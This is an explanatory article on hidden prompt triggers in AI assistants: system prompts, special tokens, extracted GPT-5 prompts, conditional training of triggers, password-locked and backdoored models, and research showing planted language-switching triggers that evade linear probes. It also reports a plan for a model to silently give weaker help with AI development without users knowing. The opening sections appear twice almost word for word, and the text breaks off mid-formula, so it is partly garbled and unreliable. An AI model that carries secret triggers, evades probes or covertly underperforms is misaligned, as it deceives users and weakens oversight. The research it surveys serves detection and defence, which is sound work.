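# Hidden prompt triggers in AI assistants: how they work, who can inspect them and how they are detected

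## What an assistant reads and who can see it

A hidden prompt trigger is a word, token or pattern in text the user does not see that switches a particular behaviour of an AI assistant on or off. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that read a stretch of text and continue it one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol. The model's context is all the text it reads before it writes the next token. The user supplies only part of the context. Much of the rest comes from the company that runs the assistant, which places a system prompt before the user's first message. Hidden context is any part of the context that the product does not show the user.

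Most hidden context is mundane, such as the date, a tone of voice or a list of available tools, but it can also include instructions to avoid a subject or favour a product. Who should be able to inspect such text became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the 319-page document that accompanied the model, where Anthropic had written that it would give less effective help with some kinds of AI development and that the user would not see this happening. Researchers protested, and Anthropic dropped the concealment within two days.

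### How software builds the context

A language model keeps no memory of its own between messages. Each time the user sends one, the software around the model rebuilds the whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which the model then continues. The order varies between products, but the system prompt usually comes near the start, followed by tool descriptions, notes the product has stored about the user, the earlier messages and the new one.

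Tool descriptions list the outside programs the model can call, such as a web browser, with instructions for calling them. They can also contain rules for the model's behavior. OpenAI's guide *Harmony Response Format* (2025) covers the text format of its downloadable gpt-oss models. It includes a browser description with the line "Do not quote more than 10 words directly from the tool output." Few users who wondered why the assistant quotes so little would think to look for the reason in the description of a browser.

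Stored memories and custom instructions are part of the product rather than the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists both among the layers that shape what users get, along with monitoring and policy enforcement. So when two people send the same message to the same model, it may receive quite different contexts.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. The transcript on the screen can therefore include messages that the model no longer reads, in addition to omitting text that it does read.

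### Roles and special tokens

Once software has joined all this into one sequence, the model needs a way to tell the company's instructions from the user's question. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) explains that after its initial training on internet text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Given "Hello!", for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continues with plausible text instead of holding a conversation. Developers therefore add special tokens that mark where a message begins, who is speaking and where the message ends. In gpt-oss, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it.

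Special tokens have their own numbers, separate from those of ordinary words. The software converts each message into ordinary tokens before putting the special tokens around it, so a user who types the characters of a marker should get ordinary text, not a working marker. Developers train the model further on many conversations in this format, until it responds to the user's message instead of extending it.

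The roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. The gpt-oss format has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In OpenAI's scheme, a "developer" is a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, and the developer message is what most people call the system prompt. The "system" message ranks above it and belongs to OpenAI. Models learn this ranking from training conversations in which the user tries to get around the system prompt and the sample reply still follows it. Following the ranking is a learned tendency, and Yeung warns against treating it as a hard security boundary.

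Visibility follows roughly the same order. According to the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes messages to and from tools. They may not be aware of developer or system messages. Developers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains, and some models also write out reasoning that neither users nor developers see, except perhaps in summary. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

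### A short invented context

Suppose a garden shop runs an assistant on another company's model, and a customer asks about slugs. The table shows the whole context in the order the model reads it. Special tokens, also hidden from the customer, separate the rows.

| Source of the text | Text | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Today is 3 March 2026. Verbosity: 3. | No |
| Shop, in its system prompt | You are the assistant of a garden shop. Recommend the shop's own brand first. | No |
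| Shop, in a tool description | Stock search: finds products by name. Do not mention products that are out of stock. | No |
| Stored memory | The user has a small dog. | Not in the chat |
| User | What can I use to kill slugs? | Yes |
| Software, after a classifier flags the message | This message concerns poisons. Do not give doses. | No |
| Software | A marker that opens the assistant's reply | No |

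A classifier is a separate program or model that sorts requests into categories, such as permitted and suspect. Here it has reacted to the word "kill". The customer may receive a brief answer that names the shop's own pellets, warns about the dog and leaves out how much to use. Each of those four features comes from a different line, none of which the customer wrote. The customer can't tell whether the dose was left out deliberately or by mistake. The shop may not be able to tell either, since it wrote two of the lines but may never see the model company's line or the flag.

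### The text above the developer's prompt in GPT-5

A case close to the table's first row appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's API, the interface through which a developer's program sends text to a model and receives the reply. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) sent GPT-5 the words "current date" and got back the correct date, 15 August 2025. Training ends well before a model's release, so the date must have reached the model some other way, and the context was the obvious route. Willison then repeated the request with his own system prompt, "speak french", and received the same date in French, so his instruction had worked without replacing the text above it.

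Willison confirmed only the date. Another user, Tommy Hughes, obtained the fuller wording by extraction, which means getting a model to repeat its hidden prompt. Hughes's version describes the model as an assistant "accessed via an API". It sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible), and instructs the model to defer to any developer or user who wants a different length. It also has an unexplained line near the end, "Juice: 64".

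Models can make up a plausible prompt when someone asks for one, so an extracted text needs support from elsewhere. This one has a fair amount:

- When Willison asked GPT-5 for its current oververbosity setting, the reply put it at about 3 out of 10.
- A line about output channels in Hughes's text is identical to one in the sample system message that OpenAI had published for gpt-oss ten days earlier. (GPT-5 might have picked up that line in training, so the match supports the format more than the numbers.)
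- A developer posted a separate copy on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *TO OPENAI*, with the same sentence about the API.

Hughes's copy also lacks the forum copy's advice against Markdown, LaTeX and tables. I would therefore treat the date as established, the verbosity setting as very likely and the exact wording as unsettled.

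## What an assistant reads and who can see it

A hidden prompt trigger is a word, token or pattern in text the user does not see that switches a particular behaviour of an AI assistant on or off. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that read text and continue it one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol. The model's context is all the text it reads before it writes the next token. The user's messages are only part of this context. Much of the rest comes from the company that runs the assistant, which places a system prompt before the user's first message. Hidden context is any part of the context that the product does not show the user.

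Most hidden context is mundane, such as the date, a tone of voice or a list of available tools, but it can also include instructions to avoid a subject or favour a product. Who should be able to inspect such text became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quoted the 319-page document that accompanied the model. In that document, Anthropic said the model would give less effective help with some kinds of AI development, and that the user would not see this happening. Researchers protested, and Anthropic dropped the invisible part within two days.

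### How software builds the context

A language model has no memory of its own between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model rebuilds the whole context as one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The system prompt usually comes near the start, followed by tool descriptions, notes the product has stored about the user, the earlier messages and the new one, though the order varies between products.

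Tool descriptions list the outside programs the model can call, such as a web browser, with instructions for calling them. They can also contain rules for how the model should behave. For example, OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide to the text format of its downloadable gpt-oss models, includes a browser description with the line "Do not quote more than 10 words directly from the tool output." A user who wondered why the assistant quotes so little would have to read the browser description to find the reason.

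Stored memories and custom instructions belong to the product rather than to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists both among the layers that users interact with, along with monitoring and policy enforcement. So two people who type the same words to the same model may be sending it quite different contexts.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. The transcript on the screen can therefore include messages the model no longer reads, and it can also omit text the model does read.

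### Roles and special tokens

Once software has joined all this into one sequence, the model needs a way to tell the company's instructions from the user's question. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) explains that developers add special tokens to mark where a message begins, who is speaking and where the message ends. In gpt-oss, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. Developers add these tokens because, after its initial training on internet text, a model only continues the text it receives. Given "Hello!", for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B carries on with text that might plausibly come next.

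Special tokens have different numbers from the tokens for ordinary words. The software converts each message into ordinary tokens, then puts the special tokens around them. If a user types the characters of a special token, the model should therefore receive them as ordinary text. Developers train the model further on many conversations in this format, until it responds to the user's message instead of extending it.

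The roles are also ranked. The gpt-oss format has five, and when instructions conflict, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In OpenAI's scheme, a "developer" is a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, and the developer message is what most people call the system prompt. The "system" message ranks above it and belongs to OpenAI. Models learn this ranking from training conversations in which the user tries to get around the system prompt and the sample reply still follows it. Yeung points out that this learned tendency is not a hard security boundary.

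The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, states that users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes messages to and from tools (OpenAI, 2025). Users may not know that developer or system messages exist, and developers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains. Some models also write out reasoning that users and developers see only in summary, if at all. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision that groups the guidance under five values. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

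### A short invented context

Suppose a garden shop runs an assistant on another company's model, and a customer asks about slugs. The table shows the whole context in the order the model reads it. Special tokens separate the rows, and the customer does not see these either.

| Source of the text | Text | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Today is 3 March 2026. Verbosity: 3. | No |
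| Shop, in its system prompt | You are the assistant of a garden shop. Recommend the shop's own brand first. | No |
| Shop, in a tool description | Stock search: finds products by name. Do not mention products that are out of stock. | No |
| Stored memory | The user has a small dog. | Not in the chat |
| User | What can I use to kill slugs? | Yes |
| Software, after a classifier flags the message | This message concerns poisons. Do not give doses. | No |
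| Software | A marker that opens the assistant's reply | No |

A classifier is a separate program or model that sorts requests into categories, such as permitted and suspect. Here the word "kill" has triggered it. The customer may receive a brief answer that names the shop's own pellets, warns about the dog and leaves out how much to use. Each of those features comes from a different line, and none of the lines appears in the chat. The customer cannot tell whether the dose was left out on purpose or by mistake. The shop may never see the model company's line or the flag.

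### The text above the developer's prompt in GPT-5

In August 2025, a case close to the table's top row turned up in OpenAI's API, the interface through which a developer's program sends text to a model and receives the reply. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" and getting back the correct date, 15 August 2025. Training ends well before a model's release, so the date must have reached the model some other way, most obviously through the context. Willison then repeated the request with the system prompt "speak french" and received the same date in French, so the developer's instruction had worked without displacing the text above it.

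Willison confirmed little beyond the date. The fuller wording comes from another user, Tommy Hughes, who obtained it by extraction, which means getting a model to repeat its hidden prompt. Hughes's version describes the model as an assistant "accessed via an API". It sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible), and instructs the model to defer to any developer or user who wants another length. An unexplained line, "Juice: 64", appears near the end.

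Models can make up a plausible prompt when someone asks for one, so an extracted text needs support from elsewhere. This one has a fair amount:

- When Willison asked GPT-5 for its current oververbosity setting, the reply put it at about 3 out of 10.
- A line about output channels in Hughes's text is identical to one in the sample system message that OpenAI had published for gpt-oss ten days earlier. (GPT-5 might have picked up that line in training, so the match supports the format more than the numbers.)
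- A developer posted another copy on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *TO OPENAI*. It has the same sentence about the API, and it completes a sentence that breaks off halfway in Hughes's version.

The forum copy lacks the verbosity lines, and OpenAI has not confirmed either text. The date is established and the verbosity setting is very likely real, but the exact wording remains uncertain.

Nothing in this text is sinister, but developers in the thread blamed it for several faults. They reported wrong dates for customers abroad, trouble in scheduling programs, and plain text where their applications needed formatting. One wrote that GPT-5 would not produce code blocks without a special prompt. Nobody in the thread measured the effect. The text also changed between models. In a later thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user posted what appears to be the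 GPT-5.2 version, which adds rules on tone and forbids stock openings such as "Great question".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced an official way for developers to control length, a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. The setting may work by changing the number in the hidden text, though Willison did not test this. Willison objected to the secrecy, arguing that API customers would find a hidden prompt much more acceptable if they knew exactly what was in it.

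### Three ways text can switch behaviour

The simplest kind of trigger is an instruction that the model understands. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes one from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", unless the user's query clearly calls for it. ChatGPT's study mode also relies on written instructions, which make the assistant guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Anyone who reads such instructions can predict roughly what they do, and a paraphrase should have much the same effect. An instruction that is in the system prompt in every conversation is a standing instruction.

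A trained trigger gets its effect from training, so the effect need not follow from the meaning of its words. For example, the gpt-oss system message includes the line "Reasoning: high". A reader can guess roughly what this means, but the line doesn't specify how much reasoning the model should write out before it answers. The model learned that from training examples. "Juice: 64" is harder to interpret. A forum user took it for a measure of reasoning effort, which is plausible, but a reader could not work that out from the words alone. Another post in the thread suggested that OpenAI might have used the sentence about the API as a training trigger, to bring out a distinct style for API customers. There is no evidence for this, and reading the sentence could not confirm it or rule it out. A trained trigger is called a backdoor when its makers keep it secret from the people who use or test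 the model.

Inserted text is added to the context only when a condition is met, like the line about poisons in the garden shop's context. Codex has a harmless example: when a user sets a goal, the software adds a prompt at the end of a turn to keep the model working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Developers in the forum thread complained of similar additions when an application supplies files or images. Inserted text can be a plain instruction or a trained trigger. A person who obtained the full system prompt when the condition was not met would not find the inserted text in it.

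### Changing the model instead of the text

Companies can also alter behaviour without adding any words. In the original Fable 5 document, Anthropic named three methods for weakening the model's help: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity while the model runs, to push the output towards or away from some trait. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is further training that changes or adds only a small share of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

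Software can apply either method to selected requests only. The context stays the same, so even a complete copy of it would not reveal the change. All three methods can produce a silent intervention, which is a change to the assistant's behaviour in a particular conversation that the company does not disclose to the user.

### Four levels of openness

A company that uses triggers can be open about them in several ways:

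- It can disclose that a kind of trigger exists. OpenAI did this in the 2025 *Model Spec* when it wrote that it may insert system messages into a developer's input.
- It can publish the wording. Anthropic does so for the system prompts of its Claude chat products, in an archive that reaches back to July 2024.
- It can tell the user when a trigger fires.
- It can show the trigger to an auditor in confidence, so that someone outside the company checks it while the public does not see it.

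These are not cumulative. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 disclosed the topics that would trigger the safeguards, the methods they would use, and an estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who received a poor answer would not have known whether the safeguards had caused it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology, which promised to make the safeguards visible. Under Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), Claude's apps pass a flagged request to an older model and tell the user which model handled it. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category of reason. The user learns that a classifier flagged the request and roughly why, but not exactly what the classifier looks for.

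Anyone can study a standing instruction once its wording is published, but for text inserted only under certain conditions, readers also need to know the condition and whether it was met in a given conversation. If a trigger was trained into the model, even an auditor who has the exact words needs to test the model or examine its training to learn what they do. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators confidential access to different versions of its models, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators could use such access to check triggers, provided they also receive the text that the company's software adds and the conditions under which it adds it.

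## How training ties a behaviour to a word in the prompt

The line "Reasoning: high" affects gpt-oss because of the examples OpenAI trained it on, and most trained triggers work the same way. The developer trains the model on similar requests with and without a certain piece of text, and supplies different sample answers in the two cases. This method, called conditional training, works equally well whether the developer publishes the trigger or keeps it secret.

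### Conditional training step by step

Let x be a user's request and t the trigger. A is the behaviour the developer wants when the trigger is in the context, and B is the behaviour the developer wants without it, usually whatever the model did before. Some training examples contain t and an answer that shows A. Others leave t out, and their answers show B. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

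L = −E[log p(A | t, x)] − E[log p(B | x)]

p(A | t, x) is the probability that the model gives answer A when its context contains the trigger and the request. E means the average over all the examples. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of a number close to 0 is a large negative number, so the minus signs make the penalty small when the model assigns the sample answer a high probability and large when that probability is low.

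An answer usually has many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the software can calculate the penalty token by token. The software then works out how a small change to each weight would alter the penalty, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples.

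Suppose a developer wants the phrase "Mode 7" in the system prompt to produce one-line answers, and wants ordinary answers the rest of the time. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, training might change the model like this:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one-line answer with "Mode 7" | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Probability of an ordinary answer without "Mode 7" | 0.90 | 0.96 |
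| Penalty from examples with "Mode 7" | 3.91 | 0.03 |
| Penalty from examples without it | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Total loss | 4.02 | 0.07 |

The model can't reach a loss this low without using the trigger. If it ignored "Mode 7", it would give one-line answers with the same probability p with or without the phrase, and ordinary answers with a probability of at most 1 − p. Its lowest possible loss would then be about 1.39, at p = 0.5.

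The examples without the trigger keep the model from applying the new behaviour to prompts that lack it. If the developer trained only on examples with "Mode 7", the model might become terse everywhere, and the probability of an ordinary answer without the phrase might fall to 0.30. That would add a penalty of 1.20 to the full formula, but a developer who left out the examples without the trigger would never calculate it.

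The formula puts no restriction on the words in t, so "Mode 7" could just as well produce long answers, or answers in Welsh.

### Control codes and reasoning switches

Researchers used the technique openly well before ChatGPT. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described a language model from the software company Salesforce with 1.63 billion weights. They divided 140 gigabytes of text into short passages and put a control code at the start of each one to indicate where it came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular forum on Reddit. The loss has the same form as the trigger half of the formula above, with the code c in place of t:

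L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c)

Here xᵢ is the next token of the passage. There are no examples without a code, but passages with other codes provide the contrast.

After this training, the model continued the same opening words differently depending on the code. Given "A knife" and the code for horror stories, it wrote about a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. Some training passages also began with the web address they came from, so a user could make up an address containing a date or a subject and get matching text. Keskar and colleagues published the codes with the data behind each one, so users could look up what a code should do.

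The nearest equivalent in current assistants is the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists five levels, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the levels for related models. For other companies' models, the table relies on two firms that sell access to them, NanoGPT and Doubleword (*Reasoning effort*).

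| Model | Documented effort levels |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Claude, through NanoGPT | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, through Doubleword | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |

Some switches are words in the prompt. According to Doubleword, users of Alibaba's Qwen models can turn off the model's reasoning by typing "/no_think" at the end of a message.

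It is less clear how the other settings reach the model. OpenAI advises developers who change the effort during a conversation to add an update and leave the original setting alone, because this preserves the cache. The cache stores the model's work on the beginning of a context and is useful only while that beginning stays the same. So the setting is probably written near the start of the context, as it is in gpt-oss, though OpenAI does not confirm this in the guide. Developers know the switch exists and roughly what it does, even if they never see the tokens that carry it.

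### Secret phrases for safety, access and ownership

Several research groups have proposed triggers that only the model's owner would know. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, review these proposals and test four uses of their own.

BackdoorAlign (2024) proposes a way to protect a model's refusals when customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret phrase is in the system prompt, and keeps adding the phrase after the customer has finished fine-tuning. The customer's examples don't contain the phrase, so they should do less to weaken the link between the phrase and the refusals.

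Other groups have used triggers as passwords. SudoLM (2025) gives authorised users a key that unlocks knowledge the model otherwise withholds, and password-locked models (2024) hide a particular capability unless the prompt contains the right key. A trigger can also mark ownership. The owner trains the model to give a distinctive reply to a secret phrase, then tries the phrase on suspected copies.

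Li and colleagues trained four fairly small models, released in 2023 and 2024, on a few hundred examples per task. Half of the examples had a trigger in the system prompt. The tasks were:

- **Safety:** the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests.
- **Identity:** the trigger makes the model name its makers in a fixed string of text.
- **Style:** the trigger makes the model start with a set friendly sentence.
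- **Access:** the trigger makes the model answer medical questions after the line "MED_ACCESS: GRANTED". Without it, the model gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere.

The table shows how often the intended behaviour appeared with the trigger and, after the slash, how often it appeared without it.

| Model | Safety | Identity | Style | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
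| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 94% / 2% | 82% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

These are strong results for the triggers themselves. Li and colleagues also conclude that the training left the models' general abilities intact, but their evidence for that is thin. In one test, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All sixteen trained models scored 0.50, about what guessing would give, so the test could hardly have revealed any damage. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on which trigger it had been trained on.

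The triggers were also less durable than they appear in the table. They mostly kept working after further training on general instructions, but training on computer code weakened some of them, and in some models the safety trigger was among the more fragile. When the researchers put all four triggers into one model, the triggers worked well in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but the access trigger became much less reliable in Gemma.

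Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as "typically transparent and semantically meaningful", but in their experiments the model's owner controls the triggers and end users cannot see them. As future work, they suggest tools for checking a model's triggers against its owner's declared policies.

### What happens when the secret leaks

Li and colleagues did not test a leaked trigger, but the way the triggers work suggests that the damage would depend on their use.

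Anyone who learns a leaked password can use the capability it unlocks. A website can cancel a stolen password in seconds, but a trained trigger is part of the model's weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or filter the phrase out of incoming messages. Filtering works only while the developer controls the servers. Some leaked passwords might be useless to ordinary users, because a trigger that was in the system prompt during training may not work in a user's message.

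An attacker gains nothing by triggering a safety phrase, because it makes the model refuse. But a customer who knows the phrase could train the model to disregard it, and anyone who controls the system prompt can leave it out. Either could disable the refusals in the *Backdoor4Good* safety task, where the trained models are supposed to refuse only when the trigger is present. In one sample exchange, a user asks for an app to evade speed cameras, and the model goes along with the request unless the system prompt contains the trigger.

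An ownership mark loses much of its value as evidence once its trigger phrase is public. The person who copied the model can block the phrase, and anyone else who knows it can give the same demonstration.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) suggested using a fixed list of control tokens instead of hidden triggers, with developers logging and testing what each token does.

### When the behaviour spreads beyond the trigger

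A behaviour trained with a trigger can also appear without it. This is why Codex's system prompt forbids talk of goblins and pigeons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could select, whose system prompt asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the scoring system used in training to encourage this personality gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

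The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the habit was concentrated where OpenAI had rewarded it. But as the mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by almost the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse because the training examples included some of the model's own answers, some of which mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

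OpenAI had rewarded a behaviour when t was present without doing enough to hold B steady when t was absent. To study this situation, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, each on one of four behaviours and under one of fifteen system prompts. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and writing programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Every example for a given model had the same system prompt, so there was no contrasting set. They then measured narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

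Behaviours trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread to many other prompts, while those trained under more distinctive prompts often did not spread. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which they think influences the model's answers under every prompt. In their explanation, training under a prompt close to the default changes this persona, so the effects appear under other prompts too.

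To test this idea, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity under each prompt before training and measured its distance from the activity under the default prompt. Behaviour trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also brought one prompt closer to the default by training the model to respond to both in the same way as it normally responded to the default. When they then trained test-cheating under that prompt, its narrowness was about zero, down from 18.5 percentage points. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default leaves much of the effect unexplained.

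A developer can limit the behaviour's spread to other prompts by penalising changes to the model's answers under a reference prompt. When Zhao and colleagues did this in one reinforcement learning experiment, test-cheating fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

Developers may be able to predict some of a trained persona's spread beyond its training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears within that subject and outside it, and finds roughly the same relationship in five models. For a model left out of the calculation, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation with a flattering persona and 67% with an unsafe one.

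A developer can also create a trigger by accident. The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which draws on seven experimental set-ups, reports that models often learn to treat incidental patterns in their training data as conditions for a behaviour. A developer whose tests lack the pattern may miss the behaviour.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers at Inria, the French national computing institute, have studied triggers in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Gaperon's makers planted these harmless triggers during the models' initial training. When the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follow an English text, the model continues in French. Another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

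A language model processes its context in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to choose the next token.

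To find out which components matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake or damaged one. Then they copied the numbers one component produced in the first run into the second run, and measured how far the second run's output moved towards French.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Each model had recognised the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. Of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for continuing ordinary foreign text in its own language, where chance would give almost none. The trigger seems to work largely through parts the model already uses to select a language.

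Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model, numbered from 0 to 31. They found three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the final position. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
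2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that position, and no feed-forward block in this stretch adds to it.
3. In layer 31, the feed-forward block turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The trigger usually worked whatever the order of the three Latin words. Four of the five rearrangements worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, nearly always stopped the trigger from working. The early layers apparently assemble each word and then detect that all three are present.

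The middle layers are where ordinary probes fail. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, in this case to tell whether the text is French or English. If h is the list of numbers at some position, the probe calculates w·h + b, where w and b come from training the probe on labelled sentences. Now suppose the trigger adds a signal s at right angles to w. Then w·s = 0, and

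w·(h + s) + b = w·h + b

The probe's score does not change with the strength of the signal. In Kulumba and colleagues' experiment, the probes correctly identified ordinary French at every layer but classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. They detected French in triggered text only at the very end. Yet replacing the numbers at the final position in any one layer removed about 95% of the trigger's effect, which shows that the signal was present in every layer.

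The experiment gives stronger evidence that the probes fail than it does for the explanation of why they fail. In layers 16 to 29, the differences between ordinary French and English sentences did not follow one stable direction, so the researchers could not confirm that the signal was at right angles to it. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences. But the result fits the overlap in attention heads, since the shared heads that stand out for French in the 8-billion-weight model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes do worst.

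A different method did detect the trigger in the middle layers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary training text to find the features that responded mainly to the trigger. Some features picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the behaviour. At layer 15, the best French and German features were equally good detectors, each scoring 0.946 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Activating a French feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The best result for German was 7%, probably because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

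All three studies began with a known trigger, and finding an unknown one requires other methods. Triggers may also act through different parts of the model if developers add them later, by fine-tuning, or if they lead to harmful behaviour.

### Cues that nobody trained as triggers

A model can acquire a trigger that never appeared as one in its training examples. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a research paper on such cases. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

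According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, one explanation in the paper is that training may favour a single rule for all subjects because it is simpler than a rule that applies old-fashioned language to birds and modern language to everything else.

Another experiment produced what the researchers call an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first *Terminator*, released that year. It had derived both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films. Checking the fine-tuning data for suspicious examples might not have revealed the backdoor, since the examples described good behaviour.

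The experiment has some bearing on hidden context, because assistants routinely receive the date there. A date in the system prompt is harmless for nearly every model, so someone who read the *Terminator* model's prompt would have no reason to single it out.

### Many weak cues that add up

A behaviour can also depend on many small choices of wording, each of which would have little effect alone. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) demonstrated this without changing any model's weights. They put irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers and varied the text in thousands of ways. In one test, the text was a list of ten animals and the question was whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7.

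The effects become simple when the researchers measure them in log-odds. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely. On this scale, the effects of the separate cues roughly add up:

log-odds ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β₁₀(s₁₀)

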